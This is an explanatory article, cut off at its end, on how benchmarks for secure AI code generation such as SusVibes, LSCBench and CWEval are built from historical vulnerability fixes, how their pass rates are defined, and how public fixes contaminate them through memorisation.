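# How benchmarks for secure code generation are built, and how contamination affects them

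## What does a benchmark for secure code generation measure?

A benchmark for secure code generation is a set of programming tasks with two kinds of test. One kind checks whether a program does what the task describes. The other runs an attack on the program or checks it for one known flaw. A language model writes a solution to each task, and the main score is the share of solutions that pass both kinds of test. Researchers build these benchmarks because language models now write much everyday software, often for people who check that a program works but never read its code.

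A benchmark for secure code generation measures whether code withstands the attacks in its tests, which usually concern a single weakness. Code that passes may still have other vulnerabilities that the tests don't cover.

### One flaw and the words for it

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the importer's folder. Suppose the importer unpacks archives into `/srv/imports` by adding each file's name to that path. A file called `report.txt` ends up at `/srv/imports/report.txt`, as it should. But whoever makes the archive chooses the names, and two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a file called `../settings.conf` ends up at `/srv/settings.conf` and overwrites whatever was there. According to MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue entry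 for this type of flaw, an attacker may be able to replace programs or libraries and so run their own code, or add an account to a password file and get past the login.

The hole in the importer is a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm. Two public catalogues describe such flaws at different levels. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry for one known vulnerability in one product. CVE-2018-1002202, for instance, describes almost exactly the importer's flaw in zip4j, a library for handling zip files. GCVE's *CWE-22*, a page in a public vulnerability database, explains that zip4j versions before 1.3.3 mishandled `../` in the names of archive entries. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a type of weakness, such as SQL injection or, here, path traversal. The research organisation MITRE maintains the CWE list. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions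 (FAQ)* describes a weakness as an underlying condition that can appear in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance in one of them, so many CVEs can be instances of the same CWE.

To repair the importer, its developers add a check that works out where each file would land and rejects any outside the folder. They save this change in the project's history as a commit, and a commit that removes a vulnerability is called a vulnerability-fixing commit. Such a commit can be as small as one added condition in one `if` statement, as in the fix for CVE-2019-12111, a flaw that let attackers crash the networking software MiniUPnP (shown in *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026).

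Benchmark makers can turn an episode like this into a task. They delete the importer from the project, write a description of what it should do, and have a model write it again. The reference patch, which is the known correct solution, is longer than the developers' fix because it contains the whole importer as well as the new check.

In recent benchmarks, the model works as a coding agent that reads the project's files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The software that gives the model these tools and runs it on the tasks is called the harness. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial harnesses, and SWE-agent is an academic one. The harness affects results enough that a score describes the model and harness together, not the model alone. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, run in Cursor, produced code that both worked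 and passed the security tests on 29% of tasks. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports 19.6% for the same model in Claude Code.

### Two test suites and three rates

The functional tests for the importer would feed it ordinary archives and compare the unpacked files with the expected ones. The security tests would feed it an archive containing `../settings.conf` and check for a new file outside the folder. The agent does not see the security tests.

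Functional tests rarely catch this kind of flaw, because developers write them for the inputs they expect. Haynes describes an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. To copy one array into another safely, the compiler's output must copy the data before it stores the array's length. An earlier version stored the length first, which made it possible to write outside the array (CVE-2023-31146). Haynes notes that every functional test in the project still passes if the two lines are swapped back to the old order.

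Each task thus has two results, and three rates follow from them. Number the tasks from 1 to *N*. Let *F* be 1 for a task if the solution passes all the functional tests and 0 if it does not, and let *S* be the same for the security tests. Then:

$$\text{functional pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

$$\text{security-only pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

$$\text{joint pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i \, S_i$$

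The product in the last line is 1 only when both results are 1. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, once each, with these results:

| Tasks | Functional tests | Security tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | pass | pass | works and resists the attack |
| 3–7 | pass | fail | works, but the attack succeeds |
| 8–10 | fail | pass | does not work, and the attack achieves nothing |

The functional pass rate is 70% (7 out of 10), the security-only rate is 50% (5 out of 10), and the joint pass rate is 20% (2 out of 10).

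Tasks 8 to 10 show the flaw in the security-only rate, since an importer that never writes a file cannot write one in the wrong place. An agent that submitted ten empty programs would score 0% on function, 100% on security alone and 0% on both together. Wu and colleagues don't treat security alone as success for this reason, writing that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with their quality control, which accepted a task only if an untouched copy failed both the functional and security tests. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because an importer that rejects every archive would look very safe despite being useless.

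The same name can refer to different scores in different benchmarks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of feature-writing tasks in Python projects. In SusVibes, "SecPass" requires functional success as well as security, so it is the joint pass rate. In LSCBench (Wu and colleagues), "SecPass" is the security-only rate, and the joint rate is called "Func∧Sec". The ten tasks above would give a SecPass of 20% under the first definition and 50% under the second. From here on, "joint pass rate" means the share of all tasks that pass both suites, whatever name the source uses.

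Real results follow a similar pattern to the ten-task example. With SWE-agent and the model Claude 4 Sonnet, Zhao and colleagues measured a functional pass rate of 61% and a joint pass rate of 10.5%. That is 122 working solutions on 200 tasks, 21 of them also secure. (In later slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Zhao reports rates of 57% and 11.8% for the best functional performer.) On LSCBench, six newer models had functional pass rates between 73.6% and 91.3%, and the best joint pass rate was 25.1%.

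Some authors also report a fourth number, the share of working solutions that are secure. In the ten-task example it is 2 out of 7, or 29%. For Claude Fable 5.1, Haynes counts 67 secure solutions among 156 working ones, or 42.9%, compared with a joint pass rate of 37.4% for the same run. The 42.9% is the more useful figure for someone who has working code and wonders whether to trust it.

The joint pass rate has a drawback of its own, which is that it mixes two abilities. A careful model that often fails to finish the job will score low. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing three models, all in the harness OpenHands, only on tasks that every one of them had solved functionally. The order turned round:

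| Model | Joint pass rate, all tasks | Secure share, tasks that all three solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 27.6% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to 5, 6 and 8 secure solutions out of 29, so the gap between first and last is three solutions. This is weak evidence that Gemini was the more careful model, but stronger evidence that ranking models by joint pass rate does not rank them by how careful they are.

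### From snippets to whole projects

Early work used short pieces of code. In 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard* tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, by having it complete small programs in situations where a security mistake was likely. Damie and colleagues report that 40% of the 1,689 programs contained vulnerabilities. Most of the benchmarks that followed also limited each task to a single function or file, and a typical solution was ten or twenty lines long. From 2025, benchmarks began to set tasks in repositories, the complete sets of files that make up projects. Zhao and colleagues report that the average SusVibes project has 162,000 lines of code and the average reference patch has 172. LSCBench, from 2026, includes some tasks of ordinary size and others in which the agent rebuilds part or all of a project's source code, about 4,100 lines on average. At that scale, an agent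 has to make many more decisions that the task description doesn't mention.

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Agent Security League, a public leaderboard that the company Endor Labs launched in April 2026. It runs commercial coding agents on the SusVibes tasks and lists each pair of harness and model separately (Compagna, 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?*). It also uses the SusVibes names for its scores, so "SecPass" is a joint pass rate. Endor Labs sells security tools, some of them for AI-written code, so it has a commercial interest in finding that such code is unsafe. However, the tasks and their tests come from the academic benchmark, and Compagna repeated four of the original runs before adding new models. Three were within three percentage points of the published figures on both scores. The fourth, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, fell from 61% to 55% on the functional score and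 from 10.5% to 7.5% on the joint score.

The League's best joint pass rate was 17.3% at launch. By November 2026 it had reached 36.9%, with Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 tied for first, according to Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Only some of the movement on the board comes from better models. The launch table gave 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, in a run dated 18 March, but a later copy of the leaderboard, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, gives 21.8% for the same pair and date. Comparing scores from different months therefore requires some care.

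### Writing, finding, exploiting and repairing

Secure code generation benchmarks test how a model writes new code. Finding, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities are different skills, which other benchmarks cover. CyberGym, for example, tests whether an agent can reproduce a known vulnerability, and ExploitGym tests whether it can write a working attack. In a repair task, the model is given the vulnerable code and told that something needs fixing. In a secure code generation task, it is told only what the importer should do, perhaps with a general reminder to be careful, and has to treat the names inside an archive as untrusted without being told to. Posts about the League sometimes call the results "fixes", which can mislead, because the agents write a missing feature without being told that it ever had a vulnerability.

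Recognising secure code is yet another skill. TOSSS, a benchmark by Damie and colleagues, shows a model two versions of a function, from before and after a security fix, and the model picks one. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the secure version in 86% of the C and C++ pairs, although the prompt did not mention security. The later leaderboard gives the same model, running in Claude Code, a joint pass rate of 10.6% on the League's tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on TOSSS and the League's projects are in Python. Still, the gap is wide enough that inferring one skill from the other is risky.

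### Contamination

Benchmarks built from historical fixes are prone to contamination because the fixes are public. Contamination is any route by which the answer to a test reaches the model before or during the test, and it takes two forms. Environment leakage comes from material that the agent can reach while it works. If the importer's project still carries its full history, the agent can look up the vulnerability-fixing commit and copy it. Memorisation, or training recall, occurs when the model reproduces a developers' fix that it saw during training. Compagna (2026), reporting on the League in June, found both and called them workspace leakage and the recall of upstream patches ("upstream" means the original project). A copied solution passes both suites just as an original one would, so nobody can tell from the joint pass rate which solutions were copied. Deleting files can prevent environment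 leakage but not memorisation. For the November result, Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the upstream fix. Memory can also lower a score, since the vulnerable version of the code is public too. Wu and colleagues report that security experts who reviewed failed attempts on LSCBench found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

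## How is a task made from a historical vulnerability fix?

A vulnerability-fixing commit supplies most of what a benchmark task needs. The code works both before and after the commit, but only the earlier version has the flaw. If the developers were careful, the commit also adds tests that distinguish the two versions. The benchmark maker still has to delete the affected feature, describe it without revealing the flaw, and get an old project running again. Zhao and colleagues automated nearly all of these steps for the SusVibes benchmark and reported how many candidates remained after each one.

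### From a fix to a feature request

One SusVibes task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's `verify_password()` function compares the password typed at login with the one on file. Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled forms that are deliberately slow to compute, so the comparison takes a measurable time. The vulnerable code skips this slow step and returns at once for accounts that have no usable password. An attacker who times the login page can infer from the quick reply that the account exists, and then target its owner with phishing or stolen passwords. The fixed code runs a dummy comparison for these accounts, so every reply takes about the same time.

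Zhao and colleagues took their fixes from ReposVul and MoreFixes, two existing collections that link commits to CVEs. These supplied over 20,000 vulnerability-fixing commits from the last ten years. Such commits often include unrelated changes. ReposVul, the source of most SusVibes tasks, had already been filtered to remove these. Zhao and colleagues used only the MoreFixes commits that scored high for relevance to the CVE.

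Restricting the set to Python projects left about 3,000 records according to the SusVibes preprint, or about 2,000 according to the version published at ICML. Two further conditions reduced these to about 450. The project had to use Python 3.7 or later, because older versions bring outdated tools. The fix also had to change the project's tests as well as its code, because a fix without test changes contains nothing that could detect the flaw.

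Each remaining commit changes both the code and the tests. The Django commit changes the code in `hashers.py`, which contains `verify_password()`, and the tests in `test_hashers.py`. Zhao and colleagues use the tests that the commit adds as the security tests. They then return the project to the commit before the fix, which still has the vulnerable code, and take the functional tests from there.

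Zhao and colleagues next run SWE-agent inside the vulnerable version of the project and show it the fix. The agent must delete every line that the fix would change, plus enough surrounding code to make up a whole feature that exists both before and after the fix. They call the deleted region a mask. The agent may only delete code, so it can't copy lines from the fix into the project.

A second run of SWE-agent writes the feature request from the deleted code and the rest of the project. It is told to write in the style of a GitHub issue, to describe what the feature should do but not how, and to leave out security. Because the deleted code is the vulnerable version, this run is not given the fix and cannot leak it. Some requests may still mention security. On Zhao and colleagues' ICML slides, the request for a task from the library GitPython begins "Add a secure repo cloning method", though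 this may be a loose paraphrase.

In a third run, the agent checks whether the request calls for each line of the reference patch, directly or by reasonable inference. If some of the code goes beyond the request, the pipeline returns to the deletion step, removes a larger region, writes a new request and tries again. This keeps the agents under test from failing because of behaviour that the request didn't call for. It also catches fixes bundled with new features, since a request based on the old code cannot justify those features.

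This step involves some tension, because the security fix must be a reasonable inference from a request that may not mention security. In the Django task, something in the request must justify a comparison whose only purpose is to use up time. A language model judges whether the request justifies the fix, and the human review that Zhao and colleagues describe covers the security tests, not the requests. About 420 candidates passed.

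### Running the three versions

An agent then has to get each project running. It reads the project's own instructions, installs the right version of Python and the right libraries in a container (a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any machine), and runs the tests there. Zhao and colleagues try the tests on three versions of the project and keep a task only if the results match this table:

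| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Masked: vulnerable version with the feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Vulnerable: the commit before the fix | pass | fail |
| Fixed: the vulnerability-fixing commit | pass | pass |

The middle row matters most because it shows that the vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests. An agent that repeats the developers' original mistake will therefore get credit for function but not for security. In the Django example, the old `verify_password()` still logs people in correctly but fails the tests from the fix. The bottom row shows that the task has a solution, and the top row shows that the starting code doesn't already pass. In SusVibes, the top row's second "fail" adds little because the pipeline runs the security and functional tests together, so code that fails the functional tests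 automatically fails the combined set.

Only 200 of the 420 candidates ran in a container and gave the right pattern of results. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would accept a secure solution that differed from the developers' own. They rewrote tests that were too narrow, and 186 tasks remained.

### The two versions of SusVibes

The preprint came out in December 2025, before that last review, and the conference version in 2026. People cite figures from both.

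| | Preprint | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 186 |
| Weakness types (CWEs) | 77 | 79 |
| Best functional pass rate | 61% | 57.0% |
| Joint pass rate of the same agent | 10.5% | 11.8% |

The number of weakness types probably rose because Zhao and colleagues corrected some labels and filled in missing ones. In both versions, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produces the most working solutions: 122 in the preprint, 21 of them secure, and 106 in the conference version, 22 of them secure. The conference version has 16 fewer working solutions but only 14 fewer tasks, so the agents' runs or the functional tests must have changed too. Better security tests alone therefore don't explain the small rise in the share of tasks with a working and secure solution.

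In the conference version, SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest joint pass rate, 12.9%, although it produced working code for only 37.1% of the tasks, fewer than another agent did.

The amount of code the mask removes also affects the score. The average reference patch has 175 lines, about 30 of which are the developers' fix. The reference patch touches a single file in 130 of the 186 tasks, and on those SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had a functional pass rate of 66.9% and a joint pass rate of 15.4%. On the 33 tasks where the patch touches more than two files, the rates were 30.3% and 3.0% (one task).

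### One vulnerability, three tasks

In LSCBench, from October 2026, Wu and colleagues turn each vulnerability, which they call a scenario, into three separate tasks that differ in how much code is deleted. In one scenario, a service attaches storage to a computer by running the system command `mount` with stored arguments that users entered. If the code joins these arguments into one line of text and passes it to a shell, a stored path such as `/data; echo hello` makes the shell run a second command. Passing the arguments as a list prevents this attack because no shell interprets them.

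In the function task, the agent fills in the one method that builds and runs the command. In the file task it rewrites the whole service class, and in the repository task it rebuilds the package that contains the class. All three specifications describe what the command must do but not how to start it. All six models that attempted the file task wrote working code. Four passed the arguments as a list, and the other two left the vulnerability in place.

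Wu and colleagues make function, file and repository tasks by deleting different amounts of code. For a function task, they delete the smallest complete function around each piece of code that the fix changed, because deleting only the changed code would reveal what the fix was. For a file task, they delete every file that the fix touched. For a repository task, they delete all of the project's source code if it has fewer than 8,000 lines, and otherwise a part of up to about that size around the fixed files. They delete all the source code in 68 of the 150 repository scenarios, but in nine they delete only the fixed files, as in a file task. On average, an agent has to replace 155 lines in a function task, 1,782 in a file task and 4,120 in a repository task.

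#### Where the scenarios come from

Most of the scenarios start from CVE-Factory, a collection of 1,177 CVEs for which others had already built working containers, so Wu and colleagues could skip the step at which SusVibes lost half its candidates. Of these, 536 had a weakness type on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous and could yield all three tasks. Wu and colleagues ranked them by a difficulty score. For a CVE *c*,

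$$D(c) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\text{pct}(\text{files}) + \text{pct}(\text{lines}) + \text{pct}(\text{repo})\right]$$

where the three terms are percentile ranks among the 536 for the number of files the fix touches, the number of lines it changes and the size of the project. A fix that ranks at 0.8 for files, 0.7 for lines and 0.9 for project size scores 0.8. The hardest CVEs in each language went in first, subject to every weakness type being present, which gave 226. CVE-Factory has little Java, so five security experts added 100 Java scenarios based on vulnerabilities in their own companies' code.

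These 326 scenarios then passed through a series of gates:

| Scenarios left | Gate | What the gate removed |
|---|---|---|
| 326 | Starting set | |
| 315 | New tests for each scenario | 11 CVEs whose tests did not separate vulnerable from fixed code |
| 267 | Cutting into three tasks | 48 scenarios without three sound tasks |
| 254 | Review of the specifications | 13 scenarios that no longer had three usable tasks |
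| 247 | Control runs | 7 scenarios in which doing nothing passed a test suite |
| 150 | Final choice by the experts | 97 valid scenarios, for the sake of balance |

The gate for new tests applies the bottom two rows of the SusVibes table. It exists because the experts found many of CVE-Factory's own tests unfit for grading.

The most common technical reason for dropping a scenario is that its code can't be cut to make a task. Some fixes only add code, and if the addition is outside any existing function or class, the vulnerable version has nothing to delete and the gap can't be described without quoting the fix. Other scenarios are dropped because a control run gives the wrong result. One control restores the reference solution, which must pass both test suites. Another uses vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments, which must fail the security tests.

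Control runs near the end used two stand-ins for an agent on all 762 remaining tasks. One applied the reference patch and passed every task. The other changed nothing and failed both suites on 754 tasks. The eight exceptions were mostly file tasks in which the service could not start without the missing code, so the attack could not succeed. An empty solution can fail a security test because LSCBench counts a test suite that cannot run as failed. Of the six models' 2,700 attempts, only 40 passed the security tests without passing the functional ones.

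#### Writing a specification without seeing the fix

The language model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the LSCBench specifications. It worked in a container with the vulnerable project and both test suites. Wu and colleagues left out the reference patch because "a writer that has seen the fix leaks it". The model could not copy inputs or expected results from the tests, and it could not give security advice in either direction. It wrote the repository specification first so that the file and function specifications would agree with it.

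A second agent, also running Qwen3.8-Max, then received the fix and checked whether any clause required the vulnerable behaviour, which would make a secure solution wrong, or gave the fix away. It rewrote such clauses so that they were true of both the vulnerable and fixed versions. One of the five experts then spent 20 to 45 minutes reviewing each scenario. A second expert repeated the review for 30 tasks and reached the same verdict on more than 93% of them.

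A clause in the specification that is true of both the vulnerable and the fixed code can still hint at the vulnerability. One task from the image library libheif concerns a crash on images that refer to other images but list none. According to its specification, the result in this case "is left open", which mentions the case without advising how to handle it. This probably makes the task a little easier than it would be with no mention, and five of the six models solved it securely.

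Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested. It scored 22.0%, in the middle of the six, and they saw no sign that having written the material helped it.

#### What the three sizes show

Claude Fable 5, which had the best joint pass rate (113 of the 450 tasks), secured all three versions of only 18 of the 150 scenarios. A model that avoids a vulnerability when it fills in a function may well introduce it when it writes the whole file.

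Functional pass rates fell as the tasks grew, for every model. Wu and colleagues describe the joint rate as flat or rising from function to repository tasks for every model, which fits their own figures only in part:

| Model | Function | File | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
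| GLM-5.3 | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate clearly falls as tasks get larger. Much of the drop seems to come from tasks it didn't complete, because its rate stays near 25% on the 52 scenarios where all six models produced working code at every size. On the same 52, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises from 23.1% to 42.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original, including its flaw, while a model designing a module from scratch chooses its own checks. The ranking of the models depends on how much code the benchmark maker removes, with GPT-5.6 Sol fifth of six on function tasks and first on repository tasks.

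### Other places to start

SusVibes tasks start from the commit just before the fix. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SecureVibeBench* that this is the wrong moment, because the developer usually introduced the flaw earlier, in an older version of the code and while working on a particular request. Their benchmark, first released as SecureAgentBench, gives an agent the project as it was just before the flaw appeared, along with a description of what the developer was trying to do. It tests whether the agent makes the same mistake in the same situation.

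Projects rarely record which commit introduced a vulnerability, so Chen and colleagues had to find it themselves. They began with 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, most of them known from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until something crashes. An algorithm traced the code in each fix back through the project's history and found plausible candidates for 1,632. They then ran the proof of concept for each and kept the 254 vulnerabilities where it triggered the flaw in the candidate commit, but not in the commit before it or in the fix. They dropped those that had no usable tests or did not suit the static analysis tool (a program that scans source code for risky patterns without running it), which left 232. Removing very complex cases and faulty descriptions left 105 tasks from 41 projects.

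The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code on 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure on 23.8%. "Secure" is slightly stricter here than elsewhere because the code must also trigger no new warnings from the static analysis tool.

Chen and colleagues' objection is a good one if the aim is to compare agents with people. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether an agent will add a feature securely to a project as it stands today. Their method also has a drawback besides the lost candidates. The developer's original commit is vulnerable, so it can serve as a standard only for function. This leaves the pipeline with no counterpart to the bottom row of the validation table, because no known solution written for that starting point passes everything.

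In *SecRepoBench*, Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method on vulnerabilities from the same source. They delete a block of code around the fix and have a model fill the gap. They used only fixes that change a single function, because fixing commits often touch unrelated functions as well, and treating every changed function as vulnerable is right only 25% to 60% of the time. The deleted block is the smallest unit of code that contains the fix, except when that unit is the fix itself, such as a three-line check. Asking a model to write only those lines would amount to asking for secure code, so the block then includes some of the surrounding code. The security test is the input that originally made the program crash.

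SecRepoBench has 318 tasks from 27 projects. In its first evaluation, each model received the unfinished function and five related functions from the project, and answered once rather than working as an agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking did best, with a functional pass rate of 43.7% and a joint pass rate of 28.0%. Much of the other models' code did not compile.

*A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers web applications in five languages. Lian and colleagues started with more than 100,000 CVE records and kept about 50,000 that had a web-related weakness, a traceable fix and a popular or actively maintained project. They then ran static analysis tools on the projects and kept a case only if a tool raised a warning on the lines that the fix had changed. This left 199 cases, which expert review reduced to 40. They made two variants of each case by renaming things and rearranging the code,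 which brought the total to 120 tasks. The benchmark also uses static analysis to grade the generated code, with rules written for each CVE. The top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 52.79, but this score combines security, code quality and consistency and is not a joint pass rate.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Tasks | Languages | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | Fixed version, block around the fix deleted | 318 | C, C++ | 28.0% joint |
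| A.S.E | Project with code from the fix deleted | 120, from 40 CVEs | Five web languages | 52.79 (combined score) |
| SecureVibeBench | Commit before the flaw appeared | 105 | C, C++ | 23.8% correct and secure |
| SusVibes | Commit before the fix, feature deleted | 200, later 186 | Python | 10.5%, later 11.8% joint |
| LSCBench | Vulnerable version, cut at three sizes | 450, from 150 scenarios | Seven | 25.1% joint |

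The last column doesn't show which benchmarks are harder, because the models span about a year and a half of progress and the prompts differ. In SusVibes the request doesn't mention security, but Zhao and colleagues add a general instruction to every task telling the agent to follow good security practice. Wu and colleagues' main runs had no such instruction. When they added one, joint pass rates rose by 15 to 21 points for three of the four models they retested.

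### What the method selects for

Benchmark builders discard nearly all the commits they collect, and this filtering affects what the benchmarks contain. Fewer than 1% of the commits that Zhao and colleagues collected became SusVibes tasks. The share is about 2% for SecureVibeBench and at most 0.04% for A.S.E.

A vulnerability can become a task only if someone has found it, published it and fixed it in code. This excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed and those that a company fixed without telling anyone. The project also has to run today. SusVibes excludes old versions of Python, then loses over half of its candidates when it tries to build and test them. This probably favours well-maintained projects with good instructions.

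The flaw must also show up in a test. For SusVibes, the developers must have written one when they made the fix, as careful teams tend to do. A benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz needs an input that triggers a detectable fault such as a crash, so a flaw that shows one customer another customer's invoices could not qualify. A.S.E needs a flaw that existing scanning tools can find. Many developers run such tools and would have a fair chance of catching these flaws, so these may be the vulnerabilities that would do the least harm if an agent introduced them.

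Some benchmarks also filter fixes by size. SecRepoBench excludes any fix that spans two functions, and A.S.E's experts discarded commits that changed very many files, whereas LSCBench favors large fixes in large projects. A model could do better on one benchmark than on another because of this difference alone.

The most important selection effect is that every task comes from a place where a human programmer got security wrong. Most everyday programming tasks are not like that, and many involve no security decision. Zhao and colleagues write that if users accept code once it passes the functional tests, it will contain vulnerabilities about 80% of the time. That is a fair summary for tasks like those in SusVibes, but it is far too high as an estimate for all the code that agents write. These five benchmarks can show how often an agent makes a security mistake where a person has already made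 one, but they can't provide the overall rate, because none of them includes a sample of ordinary tasks.

### Why a public fix is both useful and a problem

A historical fix gives a benchmark maker a vulnerability that real programmers wrote. Invented flaws tend to look like textbook exercises, and it is hard to show that a real programmer would make the same mistakes. In the Django task, experienced developers wrote the early return, it stayed in one of the most widely used web frameworks until someone reported it, and the fix shows what a secure version of the same code looks like. Other SusVibes tasks look just as ordinary. One is to turn links in an editor into HTML for the publishing system Wagtail, where the secure version has to reject links that would run a script in the reader's browser.

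This evidence is available because the projects are open. The fix to `verify_password()` is in Django's public history, along with the tests that SusVibes uses for grading, and the repaired function is in every later copy of Django. The pipeline keeps the fix out of the request and the masked code, but it can't control what a model learned earlier. Of LSCBench's 150 scenarios, 115 come from public CVEs and have the same problem.

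Memorization can also lower a model's score, especially in SecureVibeBench, where the commit that matches the task description is the one that introduced the flaw. An agent that reproduced that commit exactly from memory would pass the functional tests but fail on security. To benefit from memory, it would have to recall the later repair and fit it into the older code.

Some benchmark makers change the code so that a memorized answer no longer works. Dilgren and colleagues rename one variable in each function, so the original code won't compile if a model reproduces it from memory. They saw some word-for-word copies of the developers' code before the renaming and none afterwards. A model that has memorized the idea of a fix but not its exact text can still apply it with the new name.

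## What other sources do tasks come from, and do they resist contamination?

A benchmark maker who wants to avoid public fixes can write tasks by hand, have a language model generate them, take them from a company's private code, or plant new vulnerabilities in existing projects. These methods give the maker more control over the task, and most start without a published answer. Whether the answer stays out of training data depends largely on what the maker does with the task afterwards.

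### Scenarios written by hand

The earliest tasks were hand-written scenarios. *Asleep at the Keyboard*, the 2021 test of GitHub Copilot, used 89 of them to cover 25 weakness types, according to *SECODEPLT* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The Copilot test produced 1,689 programs, or about 19 per scenario.

CWEval is a later and more tightly controlled example. In one of its tasks, a website redirects visitors to an address they supply, and the model must write the function that checks whether the address belongs to the site. An obvious method is to check that the host name ends in `example.com`. This correctly accepts `blog.example.com`, but it also accepts `attack-example.com`, which belongs to somebody else. The secure version accepts only `example.com` or names that end in `.example.com`, with the dot.

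Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote 119 such tasks for *CWEVAL*, covering 31 weakness types in five languages. They started from public documentation about weaknesses and designed short functions that need few outside libraries. Each task comes with functional tests, security tests, a secure solution and at least one working but insecure solution. The descriptions leave out words such as "safe" and "unsafe". A language model translated the tasks between languages, and people corrected the translations.

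Writing tasks by hand gives a benchmark's maker a great deal of control. Nobody has to get an old project running, and the paired solutions prove that each task can be done both securely and insecurely. But the tasks are less realistic, because the maker decides what code surrounds the function. For instance, the prompt for a CWEval task on unpacking archives in C includes an extraction example that doesn't check file paths. Models tend to reproduce the example without adding the check. Such failures are partly due to the prompt, although real projects contain bad examples too.

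The answers are fully exposed. Peng and colleagues published the whole benchmark in January 2025, including the secure solutions.

### Successive models on CWEval

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared 32 models from seven families on these tasks. They covered three successive releases of each family's main model, plus smaller versions where these existed. With 100 solutions per task and model, the comparison rests on 380,800 programs. Their main measure is the gap between working code and code that is also secure:

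$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

Here func@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* solutions works, and func-sec@*k* is the chance that at least one both works and is secure, averaged over the tasks. With a single attempt, func-sec@1 is the joint pass rate, and the gap is the share of solutions that work but fail the security tests. If *c* of the 100 solutions to a task succeed, the chance of a success in *k* attempts is

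$$1 - \binom{100-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{100}{k}$$

If 2 of a model's 100 solutions to a task are secure, the task scores 2% for one attempt and 75% for fifty. The one-attempt score is closer to what a user gets, while the fifty-attempt score indicates whether the model can produce a secure solution at all.

Every family raised its joint pass rate for a single attempt and significantly narrowed the gap for either one attempt or fifty, but none closed it. Among the newest main models, the gap for one attempt ranges from 13 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Google's models went from 69% working code to 94%, but their joint pass rate rose by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changed.

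Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge that CWEval may have entered the training data of the later models and inflated their progress. The release dates allow a rough check:

| Family | First main model | Newest main model | Change in gap, one attempt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2024 | July 2026 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | April 2026 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | December 2025 | June 2026 | −5.6 |
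| Qwen | April 2025 | February 2026 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | July 2025 | June 2026 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | November 2025 | June 2026 | −3.7 |
| Google | February 2024 | February 2026 | −2.7 (not significant) |

The first OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google models came out before CWEval, so they cannot have trained on it, but their successors might have. OpenAI and DeepSeek narrowed the gap the most, which is consistent with leaked answers. But they also had more time to improve than the four families that started later, and Google, whose dates are similar to OpenAI's, barely narrowed the gap. Contamination may explain part of the progress, but these figures don't show how much.

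Santos de Moura and colleagues also argue that contamination cannot explain the remaining failures. One is log injection, in which an attacker puts a line break in text so that the program writes a forged log entry. Removing line breaks prevents this. A public solution has existed since January 2025, yet even the newest models omit this step from nearly all their working solutions. Some newer models also do worse than their predecessors on particular weaknesses. Publishing an answer evidently doesn't guarantee that models will learn it, but the models may still have been contaminated on the tasks where they improved.

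### Whole applications, with no published solutions

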